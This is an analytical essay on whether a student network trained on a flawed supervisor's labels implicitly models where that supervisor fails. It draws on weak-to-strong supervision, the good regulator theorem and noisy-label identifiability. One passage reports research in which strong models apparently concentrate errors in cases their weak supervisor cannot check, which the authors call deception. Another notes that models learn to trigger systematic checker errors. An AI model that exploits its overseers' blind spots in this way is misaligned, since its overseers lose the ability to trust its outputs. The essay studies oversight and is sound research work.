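# Whether fitting a supervisor's labels already amounts to an implicit model of that supervisor

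## The supervisor, the student and the question

Supervised training is a standard way to teach a neural network a task. Somebody gathers examples and attaches an answer, called a *label*, to each, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match the labels. The *supervisor* is the person or model that supplies the labels (much of the literature writes "labeler", "annotator" or "teacher"), and the *student* is the network that learns from them. A student *fits* its supervisor on a set of inputs when it gives the same output as the supervisor on all of them, regardless of how it produces those outputs internally.

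Supervisors make mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters a good deal for what follows. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) models a human label as the true answer plus an error, and splits the error into β + ρ + σ. β is the difficulty of the item, ρ is a lasting tendency of the particular annotator, and σ is the effect of circumstances in that labeling session, such as fatigue or distraction. Only σ changes when the same person sees the same item twice. In one of the paper's examples, an annotator with little medical knowledge marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false both times. In another, an annotator correctly accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, and later rejects it. The vitamin D error is a *systematic mistake*, one that recurs on an identifiable kind of input, whereas the Venus error is a random slip.

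A student can learn a pattern in its supervisor's mistakes, but it can only memorise mistakes without a pattern one at a time. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish the two kinds of error for automatic checkers, programs that mark a model's answers right or wrong while the model trains. Given the true verdict, random errors depend on neither the question nor the answer, while systematic errors are a function of both. The rate of random errors therefore stays constant through training, but the rate of systematic errors can climb as the model learns to write answers that trigger them. The label-noise literature makes much the same distinction. As *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) explains, noise is "completely at random" when the chance of a wrong label depends on nothing about the item, and "not at random" when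 it depends on the item's features as well as its true label.

A supervisor may also be less capable than its student. AI developers expect to end up in this position, because they steer their models largely by having people rate the outputs, and people cannot reliably rate, say, a million lines of intricate code. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed studying the problem early by letting a small model play the human. The arrangement is called *weak-to-strong supervision*. They train a small model on true answers, have it label a fresh set of examples, and train a much larger model on those labels. A second copy of the larger model, trained on the true answers, gives the ceiling. The usual score is the "performance gap recovered":

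(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The performance gap recovered is 0 if the student does no better than the model that taught it and 1 if it does as well as it would have with perfect labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also has a weak model teach a strong one. The weak model again stands in for people, and the strong one for the systems they may one day have to oversee.

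The student need not copy everything. Burns and colleagues found that students usually did better than their supervisors. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show how this can happen in linear regression. A student trained only on its teacher's predictions can beat the teacher if the number of labels falls in an intermediate range, but with too many labels it inherits the teacher's noise. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, build on an account in which a student takes over the part of the supervisor's error it can represent and may filter out the rest. So the worry is mainly about mistakes regular enough to learn. In the limit, the student becomes what the literature calls a human simulator, a system that answers by predicting what a human judge would say.

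If a student's errors all fall where its supervisor cannot see them, it looks very much as if the student knows where that is. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) drew roughly this conclusion in *Super(ficial)-alignment*. They trained strong models on a weak model's judgments of harmlessness, along with a second objective that conflicted with harmlessness, so the strong models had to lose accuracy somewhere. In almost every experiment, some of the loss fell on cases that the strong model knew and the weak one did not. Yang, Shen and colleagues call this deception, and suggest that the strong models may "roughly perceive what the weak models know and do not know".

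A simpler explanation is that the supervisor's labels are wrong in certain places, and the student is wrong in those places too because it trained on them. Yang and colleagues concede that wrong labels might explain the errors of the students they trained with no competing objective, and that they cannot fully separate this from active deception. On this explanation, the student has learned only a function, but one that includes the supervisor's weaknesses. Whether that amounts to a model of the supervisor depends on what such a model requires. Computing the function may be enough, or representation may require a separate variable inside the network, which a researcher could find, change and see reused elsewhere.

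### One hundred answers

Suppose a supervisor grades 100 answers, 60 short and 40 long, and half of each kind are right. The supervisor grades every short answer correctly but accepts every long one.

For each answer, the truth *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the supervisor's label *l* is 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The *competence map* *c* is the function that equals 1 for answers the supervisor labels correctly (*l* = *y*) and 0 for all others.

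| Answers | Number | Truth *y* | Label *l* | Competence *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, right | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Short, wrong | 30 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Long, right | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long, wrong | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Twenty of the 100 labels are wrong, so the supervisor is 80% accurate. When the only possible labels are 0 and 1, any two of the true answer *y*, the supervisor's label *l* and the label's correctness *c* (1 if right, 0 if wrong) determine the third. The label is *y* where *c* = 1 and 1 − *y* where *c* = 0, so *l* = *yc* + (1 − *y*)(1 − *c*).

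The supervisor's *blind spot* is the kind of input on which its labels do not track the truth, which here means all forty long answers. The supervisor accepts all 20 right ones and all 20 wrong ones, so twenty of its labels are correct, but only by luck. Among short answers, it accepts all 30 right ones and none of the 30 wrong ones. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) instead uses the phrase for the errors that a checker fails to detect, which here would be only the twenty wrong long answers.

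A supervisor could realistically misjudge answers because of their length. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve AI judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, and ten of the twelve favored the longer response more often than the humans did. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), length systematically confounds human preferences too. But the sharp boundary in the example is an idealisation, because real supervisors also miss many mistakes in short answers. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people faced with a wrong AI answer judged it correctly an estimated 54% of the time when it was of medium length, 31% when it was long and 25% when it was short.

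Researchers have also introduced length errors on purpose. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker with length-based false positives, and Burns and colleagues made synthetic labels by flipping the true labels on the longest items. Flipping is a slightly different fault from the one here, because a flipped label is reliably wrong. Anyone who knew about the flip could reverse it and recover the truth, whereas the label "accept" on a long answer gives no information about whether the answer is right.

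### Three students with the same answers

Three students now train on the 100 labels, and each ends up fitting all of them.

The *table student* stores the label of every item and, given an answer, returns the stored label. It doesn't need to represent length or correctness, and it has no label to return for a 101st answer.

The *rule student* measures the answer's length first. If the answer is long, the student accepts it. If the answer is short, the student checks whether it is right and returns the result. Of the hundred answers, it checks only the sixty short ones.

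The *two-part student* works out the truth for all 100 items. It also has a separate variable for whether the supervisor would judge each item correctly. The student returns the truth when this variable is 1 and the opposite when it is 0.

When a long answer is wrong, the table student finds a stored 1. The rule student sees that the answer is long and returns 1 without reading further. The two-part student works out that *y* = 0 and, because its variable is also 0, turns the 0 into a 1. The three students give identical outputs on all 100 answers. They and the supervisor all score 80%, and the ceiling is 100%, so the share of the performance gap they recover is (80 − 80)/(100 − 80) = 0. As EleutherAI points out, any student that perfectly imitates its supervisor, including its flaws, recovers none of the gap.

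The two-part student cannot set its variable from length alone. The variable is always 1 on short answers, but on long answers it has to be 1 for the right ones and 0 for the wrong ones, so the student must have already worked out which answers are right. The rule student needs only a single test for length to settle every long answer. The two-part design is a roundabout way of producing these labels, because it first finds the correct answer and then corrupts it.

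Networks do sometimes work in something like this roundabout way. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on addition problems with a few false sums mixed in, until the models reproduced the false sums almost perfectly. The models seemed to do the arithmetic on those items and then override the result, rather than skip the arithmetic and fetch a stored answer, since the researchers could often read the correct digit from the middle layers of a model that went on to output the false one. Du and colleagues chose the false sums at random, though, so the labels had no blind spot for a variable to represent.

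### What a student might represent

"The student knows where its supervisor fails" can mean several things, and the example pulls them apart.

It could mean that the student represents which items have wrong labels, which are the twenty answers with *c* = 0. To identify them without a stored list, a student needs the truth about long answers.

It could instead mean that the student represents the blind spot, which is that labels on long answers are unreliable. A student could represent this without knowing anything about any single answer, so it might be unable to identify which of the forty labels are wrong. Conversely, a student with the list of twenty might never represent that every item on it is long.

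It could also mean that the student represents what the supervisor knows, which the labels reflect only indirectly. On the twenty right long answers, the label is correct even though the supervisor doesn't know whether the answer is right. A supervisor could also recognize that a long answer is wrong but approve it out of haste, and the labels would be the same. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* makes the related point that a lazy checker that approves everything can miss as many errors as one that shares the student's weaknesses.

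Experimenters need some proxy for knowledge, and the choice matters. Yang and colleagues count a case as known to a model if, after training on true answers, the model puts at least 0.75 confidence in the right choice. A weak supervisor with 0.6 confidence in the right choice would therefore label the case correctly but still count as not knowing it.

In engineering practice, an explicit model of a supervisor's competence can exist without any student containing it. One of the weak-to-strong methods in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, fits a model of the weak teacher's error rates. For each item, it estimates how likely the teacher is to give each label under each possible true label, using features such as the teacher's own confidence. In the 100-answer example, a perfect version would show that the supervisor accepts all long answers, all correct short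 answers and no incorrect short answers. The method uses this estimate to correct the labels before the student trains on them, and the finished student runs without the estimate.

There are two competing criteria for when a student itself has such a model. Under the *encoding criterion*, a student models its supervisor if one can recover the supervisor's competence from the student's input-output behaviour. Under the *separate-variable criterion*, a student models its supervisor only if some internal state of the student represents the supervisor's competence, is distinguishable from the rest of what the network computes, and affects the output. Because the encoding criterion depends only on behaviour, it must classify all three students the same way as far as the 100 answers go, while the separate-variable criterion can distinguish between them.

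## What a student's answers reveal about where its supervisor fails

The encoding criterion depends only on the student's answers. A student that fits its supervisor meets it easily if whoever reads those answers also knows the correct ones.

In the example, the student reproduces the supervisor's labels, so a reader who knows the truth can rebuild the whole competence map by marking each label that differs from the truth as a mistake. This works just as well with more than two possible labels.

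The criterion is strongest when the student also matches the supervisor on answers the supervisor never labeled. An auditor could then run a thousand new answers of known quality through the student and learn which ones the supervisor would have misjudged. It is hard to deny that such a student carries information about the supervisor's competence.

If we don't know which answers are correct, though, the student's outputs can't rule out any competence map. For any of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible maps of the hundred answers, we can set the truth equal to the label wherever the map has a 1 and to the opposite of the label wherever it has a 0. A supervisor with that competence would then have produced exactly these labels. For example, the supervisor would be perfect if all 70 accepted answers were right and all 30 rejected ones wrong, and wrong every time if the reverse were true, but the student would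 behave the same in both cases.

### Counting the bits

Information theory puts numbers on this. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no matter with probability *p* is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

measured in bits. It is 0 when the matter is certain and 1 when the odds are even. Pick one of the hundred answers at random. The chance that its label is wrong is 0.2, so a reader who knows only the overall proportions faces an uncertainty of

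H(0.2) = 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.8 × 0.322 = 0.722 bits.

Suppose the reader now sees the student's output. The 30 rejected answers all have correct labels, so no uncertainty remains there. Among the 70 accepted answers, 20 have wrong labels, which leaves H(20/70) = 0.863 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.863 = 0.604 bits, so seeing the output removes 0.722 − 0.604 = 0.118 bits.

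Suppose instead that the reader sees only the answer's length. The 60 short answers all have correct labels, while half of the 40 long ones have wrong labels. That leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether each long answer's label is correct, or 0.4 bits on average across all 100 answers. Knowing the length therefore removes 0.322 bits, nearly three times as much as knowing the student's output. Knowing both removes no more than knowing the length alone, because the student accepts every long answer and the short ones all have correct labels.

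Knowing only the truth leaves a little less uncertainty than knowing only the output. All 50 right answers have correct labels, and 20 of the 50 wrong ones have incorrect labels, which leaves 0.5 × H(0.4) = 0.485 bits. Knowing both the truth and the output leaves no uncertainty.

| What the reader knows | Bits still uncertain | Bits removed |
|---|---|---|
| Proportions only | 0.722 | 0 |
| Output | 0.604 | 0.118 |
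| Length | 0.400 | 0.322 |
| Output and length | 0.400 | 0.322 |
| Truth | 0.485 | 0.236 |
| Output and truth | 0 | 0.722 |

(One row is off by 0.001 because of rounding.) Separately, output and truth remove a total of 0.354 bits, less than half of what they remove together, so most of the information comes from comparing the two.

These figures overstate what a reader without the true answers could infer, because they assume the reader already knows, for instance, that every rejection is correct. Someone who has only the outputs, without such proportions, could not even calculate the 0.118. Comparing the outputs with the true answers requires no such knowledge, because any mismatch is visible.

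So the encoding exists only for a reader who has the true answers, and the criterion should state what else that reader may have. A reader who also had the supervisor's labels could recover the same competence map from a student trained on true answers with no connection to this supervisor. If that counted, every accurate student would model every supervisor. The reader must therefore have the true answers but not the labels. The student's contribution is then the 0.485 bits of uncertainty that its output removes for that reader.

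This makes the criterion less useful in practice. People worry about flawed supervisors mostly where nobody can check the answers, and in those cases only an ideal reader has access to the encoding.

### Regulators as models

The idea that competent behaviour contains a model predates large neural networks. Its best-known source is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), a paper in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby consider a regulator, the system it regulates, and the outcomes the two produce together. In one example, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The hunter's brain is the regulator, the bird's angle and the wind disturb the shot, and a good outcome is a hit.

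Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible, which means that the outcomes vary as little as the situation allows, whether or not they are good. They prove that the simplest successful regulator chooses its action as a function of the system's state.

The proof is short. If the regulator's actions in some state sometimes lead to outcome A and sometimes to outcome B, shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would lower the entropy of the outcomes. An optimal regulator can't be improved this way, so all the actions it takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome. Keeping only one of those actions for each state therefore loses nothing and leaves a mapping from states to actions, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

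The title is a much stronger claim than that. Conant and Ashby allow that some equally successful regulators are not models, but call them unnecessarily complex. John Wentworth points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that a regulator that copies the system's state as its output would count as a model of the system. A regulator that takes the same action in every state can also count as one. And a low-entropy outcome need not be good. The discussion of *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives the example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F, which counts as a good regulator.

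The proof also assumes the regulator can observe the system's state directly. Wentworth notes that even when the regulator has to infer the state from other inputs, the argument shows only that it is equivalent to one that first reconstructs the state and then acts on it. Similarly, the rule student is equivalent to the two-part student on all hundred answers, but it reconstructs neither the truth of a long answer nor the supervisor's competence on it.

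Wentworth's repair is more useful here because it identifies conditions that force a regulator to keep a model. Information arrives in two rounds. After the first, the regulator stores the smallest summary it can. The second determines which of many "games" it must play. If the games are varied enough that any two states of knowledge call for different play in at least one of them, an optimal regulator has to store everything the first round revealed about the system. The summary then matches the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the system's possible states.

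Suppose a student reads one of the hundred answers, stores a note, and only afterwards learns what it must report. If it can only be asked what the supervisor would say, the note has to separate the 70 accepted answers from the 30 rejected ones, which takes 0.881 bits on average. If it might also be asked whether the answer is right, the note has to separate three groups: 50 right answers, 20 wrong answers that the supervisor accepts, and 30 wrong answers that the supervisor rejects. That takes 1.485 bits on average, and the group of 20 is exactly the set of mislabeled answers. The extra 0.604 bits equals the uncertainty of the reader who saw only the output. Training on the supervisor's labels tests only whether the student can report what the supervisor would say, so it never requires the student to store those extra bits.

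### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) avoids the loose notion of a model and examines whether an agent that succeeds at many different goals must have learned how its environment works. Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that it need not, because the world is its own best model.

Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to other states with fixed probabilities, and every state is reachable from every other. A *world model* is an estimate of those probabilities with a bounded error. The agent receives a goal and chooses actions. A goal can be a sequence of steps to complete in order, and the number of steps is its depth. A goal can also be to complete either of two sequences. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent must succeed with a probability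 of at least (1 − δ) times the best that any agent could achieve, so δ = 0 requires optimal performance.

The extraction procedure uses only the agent's choices. To estimate the probability *P* that pushing a certain door opens it, the procedure gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can take action *a* first and then push the door 25 times, returning to it after each push, with the door opening at most *k* times. Or it can take action *b* first and then push the door 25 times, with the door opening more than *k* times. The agent can't affect how often the door opens, so all it can do is pick the likelier alternative, and its first action shows which one it picked.

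At *k* = 25 the first alternative cannot fail, but at low values of *k* the second is usually more likely to succeed. As *k* rises from 0, the agent switches at about the median number of openings. Dividing the switching point by 25 gives an estimate of *P*. For a door that opens half the time, an optimal agent switches at 12 or 13 (at 12 the two alternatives are equally likely to succeed), so the estimate is 0.48 or 0.52.

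Theorem 1 limits how far the estimate can be from the truth:

|estimate − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Twenty-five attempts correspond to a goal of depth 51. With *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1, and a depth of 5,001 lowers it to 0.01. The guarantee is weak for rare events. At *P* = 0.01 and depth 51, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability, so a competent agent may have learned almost nothing about how often such an event occurs.

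Richens and colleagues also ran the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents with 10,000. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, yet the recovered model was still fairly accurate. However, the researchers had built these agents to plan with an explicit model, so the experiment is better evidence for the extraction procedure than for the claim that an agent built without a model would acquire one.

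The theorem establishes that the agent's policy encodes the environment's probabilities, but Richens and colleagues are clear that it does not establish that the agent uses them. This is the encoding criterion applied to environments. To recover the probabilities, the reader needs to know that the agent is competent at the goals, rather than needing to know the truth, as before. If the agent is competent at only some of the goals, the recovery can fail. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows how to construct a wrong model of the environment under which the same policy still performs well on a limited set of goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the positive result to agents that act partly at random and to agents that see only part of their surroundings, but it gives an exception. If all states look alike to the agent,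 its best policy may not depend on the probabilities, in which case they cannot be recovered from it.

### Agents that aim only at the next step

Richens and colleagues call an agent myopic if it is optimal only for goals it must achieve immediately after its first action. They prove in Theorem 2 that one can derive only the trivial bounds of 0 and 1 on any transition probability from such an agent's policy.

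The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then as good as any other for an immediate goal, so whatever the agent does is optimal, regardless of the probability of a given transition. The same policy is therefore compatible with every value of that probability from 0 to 1, and no procedure can narrow the range.

Even a short-sighted agent carries information about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, start from complete ignorance about the transition probabilities and calculate how much one learns from seeing the optimal policy for a single reward. With *n* states and *m* actions, the answer is exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits, even for an agent that looks only one step ahead, provided it might start in any state. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is 46.4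 bits, spread over 1,900 independent probabilities. An optimal policy shows which action is best in each state, which rules out many environments but leaves the size of any single probability open.

Richens and colleagues do not discuss students trained on labels, so what follows is an inference from their result. Such a student is much like a myopic agent. It labels one answer at a time, and the training procedure scores each label immediately. Its output does not affect which answers come later, and its goal never changes. It needs only to pick the label the supervisor would pick, much as a myopic agent needs only to pick the best action. The proof method also carries over. Richens and colleagues keep the policy fixed while they vary the environment. With labels, one can keep the outputs fixed while varying the truth, and the student still fits the labels perfectly under every possible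 competence map.

The likeness has a limit, because the student's outputs reveal the supervisor's labels in full but not whether those labels are right. The inference also covers only what a student must learn to fit the labels, and a large model already trained on a vast body of text may have learned far more. Richens and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own method, since an agent may plan badly with a good model, in which case its behaviour would understate how good that model is.

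### Models that an observer attributes

If the reader has to supply part of the information, one might go further and treat the model as partly the reader's own, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) do in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They agree that Conant and Ashby's proof does not establish the claim in its title, and they prove a theorem that covers every good regulator by changing what it means to have a model.

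An agent with internal states acts on an environment and receives sensor readings from it. An observer decides which combined states of agent and environment are good. The agent counts as a good regulator if there is some set of good combined states that the pair never leaves once it is inside. The observer can then attribute beliefs to the agent by treating the environment states that occur alongside each internal state in that set as the ones the agent considers possible when it is in that internal state.

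Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees, and its heater is on only when the room is between 19 and 23. When the heater is on, an observer takes the thermostat to believe that the room is between 19 and 23 degrees. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs attributed in this way always update consistently. After each action and reading, the states the thermostat is taken to consider possible include every state that a careful reasoner would still consider possible, though they may include others.

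Because the theorem is so general, some of the models it covers are trivial. A doorstop counts as a good regulator because it holds a door open, but it has only one internal state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes, whatever the door does. A detective, by contrast, gathers clues and rules out suspects, and the attributed beliefs change as the investigation proceeds. Virgo and colleagues place many real systems between these two. They also stress that different observers may attribute different models to the same system, although the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real.

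Richens and colleagues would object to giving the observer this much importance. They criticize related results that assign beliefs and preferences to any agent whose choices are consistent enough, because one can assign a model even to an agent that acts entirely at random. Their own theorem can recover the environment's actual probabilities because the agent has to be good at something difficult.

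In the example, the student behaves more like the doorstop than the detective on long answers. An observer can attribute to the student the correct belief that the supervisor will accept a long answer, but this belief is the same for all forty, whether the answer is right or wrong. On short answers, the attributed belief varies with the quality of the answer, so the attributed model varies least in the supervisor's blind spot.

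### Whether a lookup table passes

The simplest objection to the encoding criterion is that it is too easy to meet. The table student, which only looks up stored labels, meets it, and so does a sheet of paper with the hundred labels written on it. If a sheet of paper counts as a model of the supervisor, the criterion seems to miss what people mean when they ask whether a student knows where its supervisor fails.

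A defender can reply that models come in degrees, and that the table has a very poor one. Ruffini (2025) gives a definition that fits this reply in *The Algorithmic Regulator*. A regulator contains a model of its world if knowing the regulator makes the shortest complete description of the world shorter, and the amount saved measures how much of a model it contains. The regulator need not contain a working copy of anything. By this measure, the table saves at most the length of a list of a hundred labels. The rule student saves that much and also covers every answer the supervisor will ever grade, as long as the supervisor's habits don't change.

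The two students differ on the 101st answer. Suppose it is long and wrong. The table student has no label for it, so an auditor learns nothing about the supervisor. The rule student accepts it, and the auditor, who knows it is wrong, can conclude that the supervisor would have made a mistake. A bigger table would help only if it already listed the new answer. Hundred-word answers drawn from a vocabulary of ten thousand words have 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, far more than any memory could hold. A student that fits its supervisor on arbitrary new answers must therefore have found some regularity in the labels.

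I think this reply succeeds against the table, but it gives up a yes-or-no verdict. Under the graded version, a student models its supervisor to some degree, depending on how much of the supervisor it captures. The sheet of paper still passes, but its score is so low that passing means little.

But a student can become more general in two ways, and the reply relies on only one of them. The student may handle more inputs, or it may handle more kinds of question about the same input. Wentworth's varied games and the varied goals of Richens and colleagues are both of the second kind, and in both cases the variety makes a model necessary. Label-fitting can extend to an unlimited number of new answers while the question stays the same. The rule student could predict the supervisor's verdict on every long answer without working out whether any of them was right.

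Testing on more inputs cannot distinguish the rule student from the two-part student either. If each continues past the hundred answers by its own method, and the supervisor's habits stay the same, they will agree on every new answer too. Any criterion that depends only on behaviour must then give them the same score, however finely it is graded.

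## Why the same labels fit many accounts of the supervisor

Every competence map fits the hundred labels if one chooses the truth to match, and a change of notation makes it easy to see why. Let *Y* be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, let *L* be +1 for accept and −1 for reject, and let *C* be +1 where the label is correct and −1 where it is not. The formula from the worked example then becomes

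*L* = *Y* × *C*

The labels fix this product for every answer and leave both factors open. Picking one factor determines the other, so the labels fit 2¹⁰⁰ complete accounts of the supervisor, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Four of them are:

| Account | Right answers | Correct labels | Supervisor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 30 short, 20 long | All but the 20 on wrong long answers | 80% |
| Infallible supervisor | The 70 accepted ones | All | 100% |
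| Supervisor always wrong | The 30 rejected ones | None | 0% |
| True account inverted | The 50 that are really wrong | Only the 20 on wrong long answers | 20% |

Accounts in which the supervisor is always right or always wrong are degenerate, because *C* is constant and the truth is either the labels or their reverse. Flipping the signs of both *C* and the truth in any account leaves the labels unchanged, since the two minus signs cancel.

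Partial knowledge of the supervisor still leaves many possible accounts of it. If someone knows only that exactly 80 of the supervisor's 100 labels are correct, there are 5.4 × 10²⁰ possible accounts, one for each way of choosing the 20 mistakes. If they also know that every label on a short answer is correct and that half of the labels on the 40 long answers are correct, 138 billion accounts remain.

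### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a similar result about inferring what people want from what they do. People plan badly in systematic ways, so an action may reflect a desire or a mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two unknowns. The *reward function* *R* gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The *planner* *p* takes a reward function and returns a *policy*, a choice of action for every situation. The planner captures all of the person's rationality and bias. A pair (*p*, *R*) is *compatible* with the person's policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows π perfectly, so a shortage of data plays no role.

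Their Theorem 1 states that for any reward function and any policy π, some planner maps that reward function to π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. Observed behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Lemma 6 lists three compatible pairs that anyone can build from the policy π alone. One combines a planner that always returns π with a reward of zero everywhere, which describes a person who wants nothing and acts this way regardless. Another combines a "greedy" planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. This describes a perfectly rational person who wants to do exactly what they do. The third negates both the greedy planner and its reward, which describes a person who wants the opposite and always picks the action they want least.

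For labels, the policy corresponds to the supervisor's verdicts, the reward to the truth, and the planner to whatever turns truth into verdicts. The greedy pair then describes a supervisor who is always right, and its negation describes one who is always wrong.

The planner that ignores its input has no exact counterpart among competence maps. A planner specifies what the person would do under every possible reward, but a competence map records only whether the actual label is correct. Describing a supervisor who accepts an answer regardless requires stating what it would do if the answer were right and what it would do if the answer were wrong. The four possible rules for each answer are to follow the truth, reverse it, always accept and always reject. Two of these rules fit any given truth and label, so this richer description allows 4¹⁰⁰ accounts instead of 2¹⁰⁰. The supervisor in the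 example follows the "always accept" rule on long answers, but its competence map cannot show this for the 20 that are right.

The parallel is also loose because truth is easier to determine than reward. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to Hume's argument that facts about the world never settle what ought to be. But people can at least sometimes check whether an answer is right.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

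Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits, but that preference doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs are only slightly more complex than the policy, so they are close to the minimum.

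Armstrong and Mindermann's informal simplicity theorem compares pairs of a planner and a reward with a "reasonable" pair, one that matches human judgments about a person's biases. Some degenerate pairs are simpler than the reasonable one, and a pair with exactly the opposite reward is about equally simple, since negation adds only two minus signs. They illustrate the opposite reward with a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confident play as a sign that he has the better hand.

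They can prove that the degenerate pairs are near the minimum, but they only conjecture that the reasonable pair is well above it. They reason that human biases involve a lot of arbitrary detail. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The result also depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the program for the true pair is the single character "0" and every other pair takes a very long program. Switching between any two languages changes program lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as negating a pair or turning a policy into a reward function take only short programs. Penalising running time as well as program length still does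 not single out the true pair.

In the example, a program that reproduces the labels has to test an answer's length and check short answers. The account with an infallible supervisor adds only the statement that the supervisor is always right. The true account must also specify which long answers are right, although no label depends on this. If checking long answers takes extra skill, the true account is longer, and a preference for simplicity favors the infallible supervisor. If the same routine checks both kinds of answer, the two accounts are about equally long, and simplicity favors neither.

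### One observed rate, many error rates

The research on learning from noisy labels meets the same problem in terms of probabilities. Suppose that a fraction *r* of answers are right and that the supervisor flips each label with probability *f*. The fraction it accepts is

*r*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *r*)*f*

In the example, the supervisor accepts 70% of the answers. If labels are flipped at a uniform rate, this fits *r* = 100% with 30% flips, *r* = 90% with 25% flips (0.675 + 0.025), or *r* = 70% with no flips. In fact, half of the answers are right, and the supervisor accepts all of those and 40% of the wrong ones. An observer who assumes uniform flipping can never reach this account, because when half of the answers are right, uniform flipping always gives an acceptance rate of 50%.

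Allowing different error rates for right and wrong answers makes the true account possible again, but it also allows more competing accounts. In *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022) give two accounts that both fit an item with a 70% chance of a positive label. Either the item is certainly positive and 30% of labels flip, or it is positive with probability 0.7 and the supervisor mislabels 10% of positives and 23.3% of negatives.

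A noise transition matrix is a table that gives the probability of each label for each true answer. Multiplying it by the probabilities of the true answers gives the probabilities of the observed labels. If the table is known, one can work back from the observed labels to the probabilities of the true answers. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains that if the table is unknown, more data brings an estimate of the product closer to its true value but doesn't guarantee better estimates of the two factors. A problem is *identifiable* if the data allow only one solution.

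Collecting more labels for each item can make the problem identifiable. With yes-or-no labels, there are three unknowns: the fraction of right answers, the chance of accepting a right answer and the chance of accepting a wrong one. One label per item yields one observable proportion. Two labels with the same error rates yield two, because an item can have zero, one or two acceptances and the proportions must add up to 1. Three labels yield three, as many as there are unknowns. Liu and colleagues prove that three labels are necessary and sufficient if they are independent given the truth about the item and each is "informative", which for a yes-or-no question means that the chance of accepting a right answer differs from the chance of accepting a wrong one.

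Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, drop the requirement that labels be informative and find that a question with *K* possible answers needs 2*K* − 1 labels per item. That is again three for a yes-or-no question, but 1,999 for a question with a thousand possible answers.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show that two annotators can be enough if the items also fall into two groups with different proportions of right answers and each annotator's error rates are the same in both groups. The six unknowns are four error rates and two proportions, and each group supplies three observable quantities: how often each annotator accepts and how often both do. But exchanging "right" and "wrong" still leaves the data unchanged, as in the inverted accounts above, so Hanada and Futami have to assume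 that a designated annotator accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

Hanada and Futami also show that treating annotators as infallible can make a classifier's probabilities less accurate. They simulated annotators with known error rates and used the labels to adjust the probabilities that various classifiers assign to their predictions. On a dataset about incomes, these probabilities were initially off by an average of 6.6 percentage points. Adjusting them to match the raw labels with one common method increased the error to 9.2 points, while first correcting the labels for estimated error rates reduced it to 0.8. The simulated errors satisfied the correction method's assumptions, but real annotators' errors may not.

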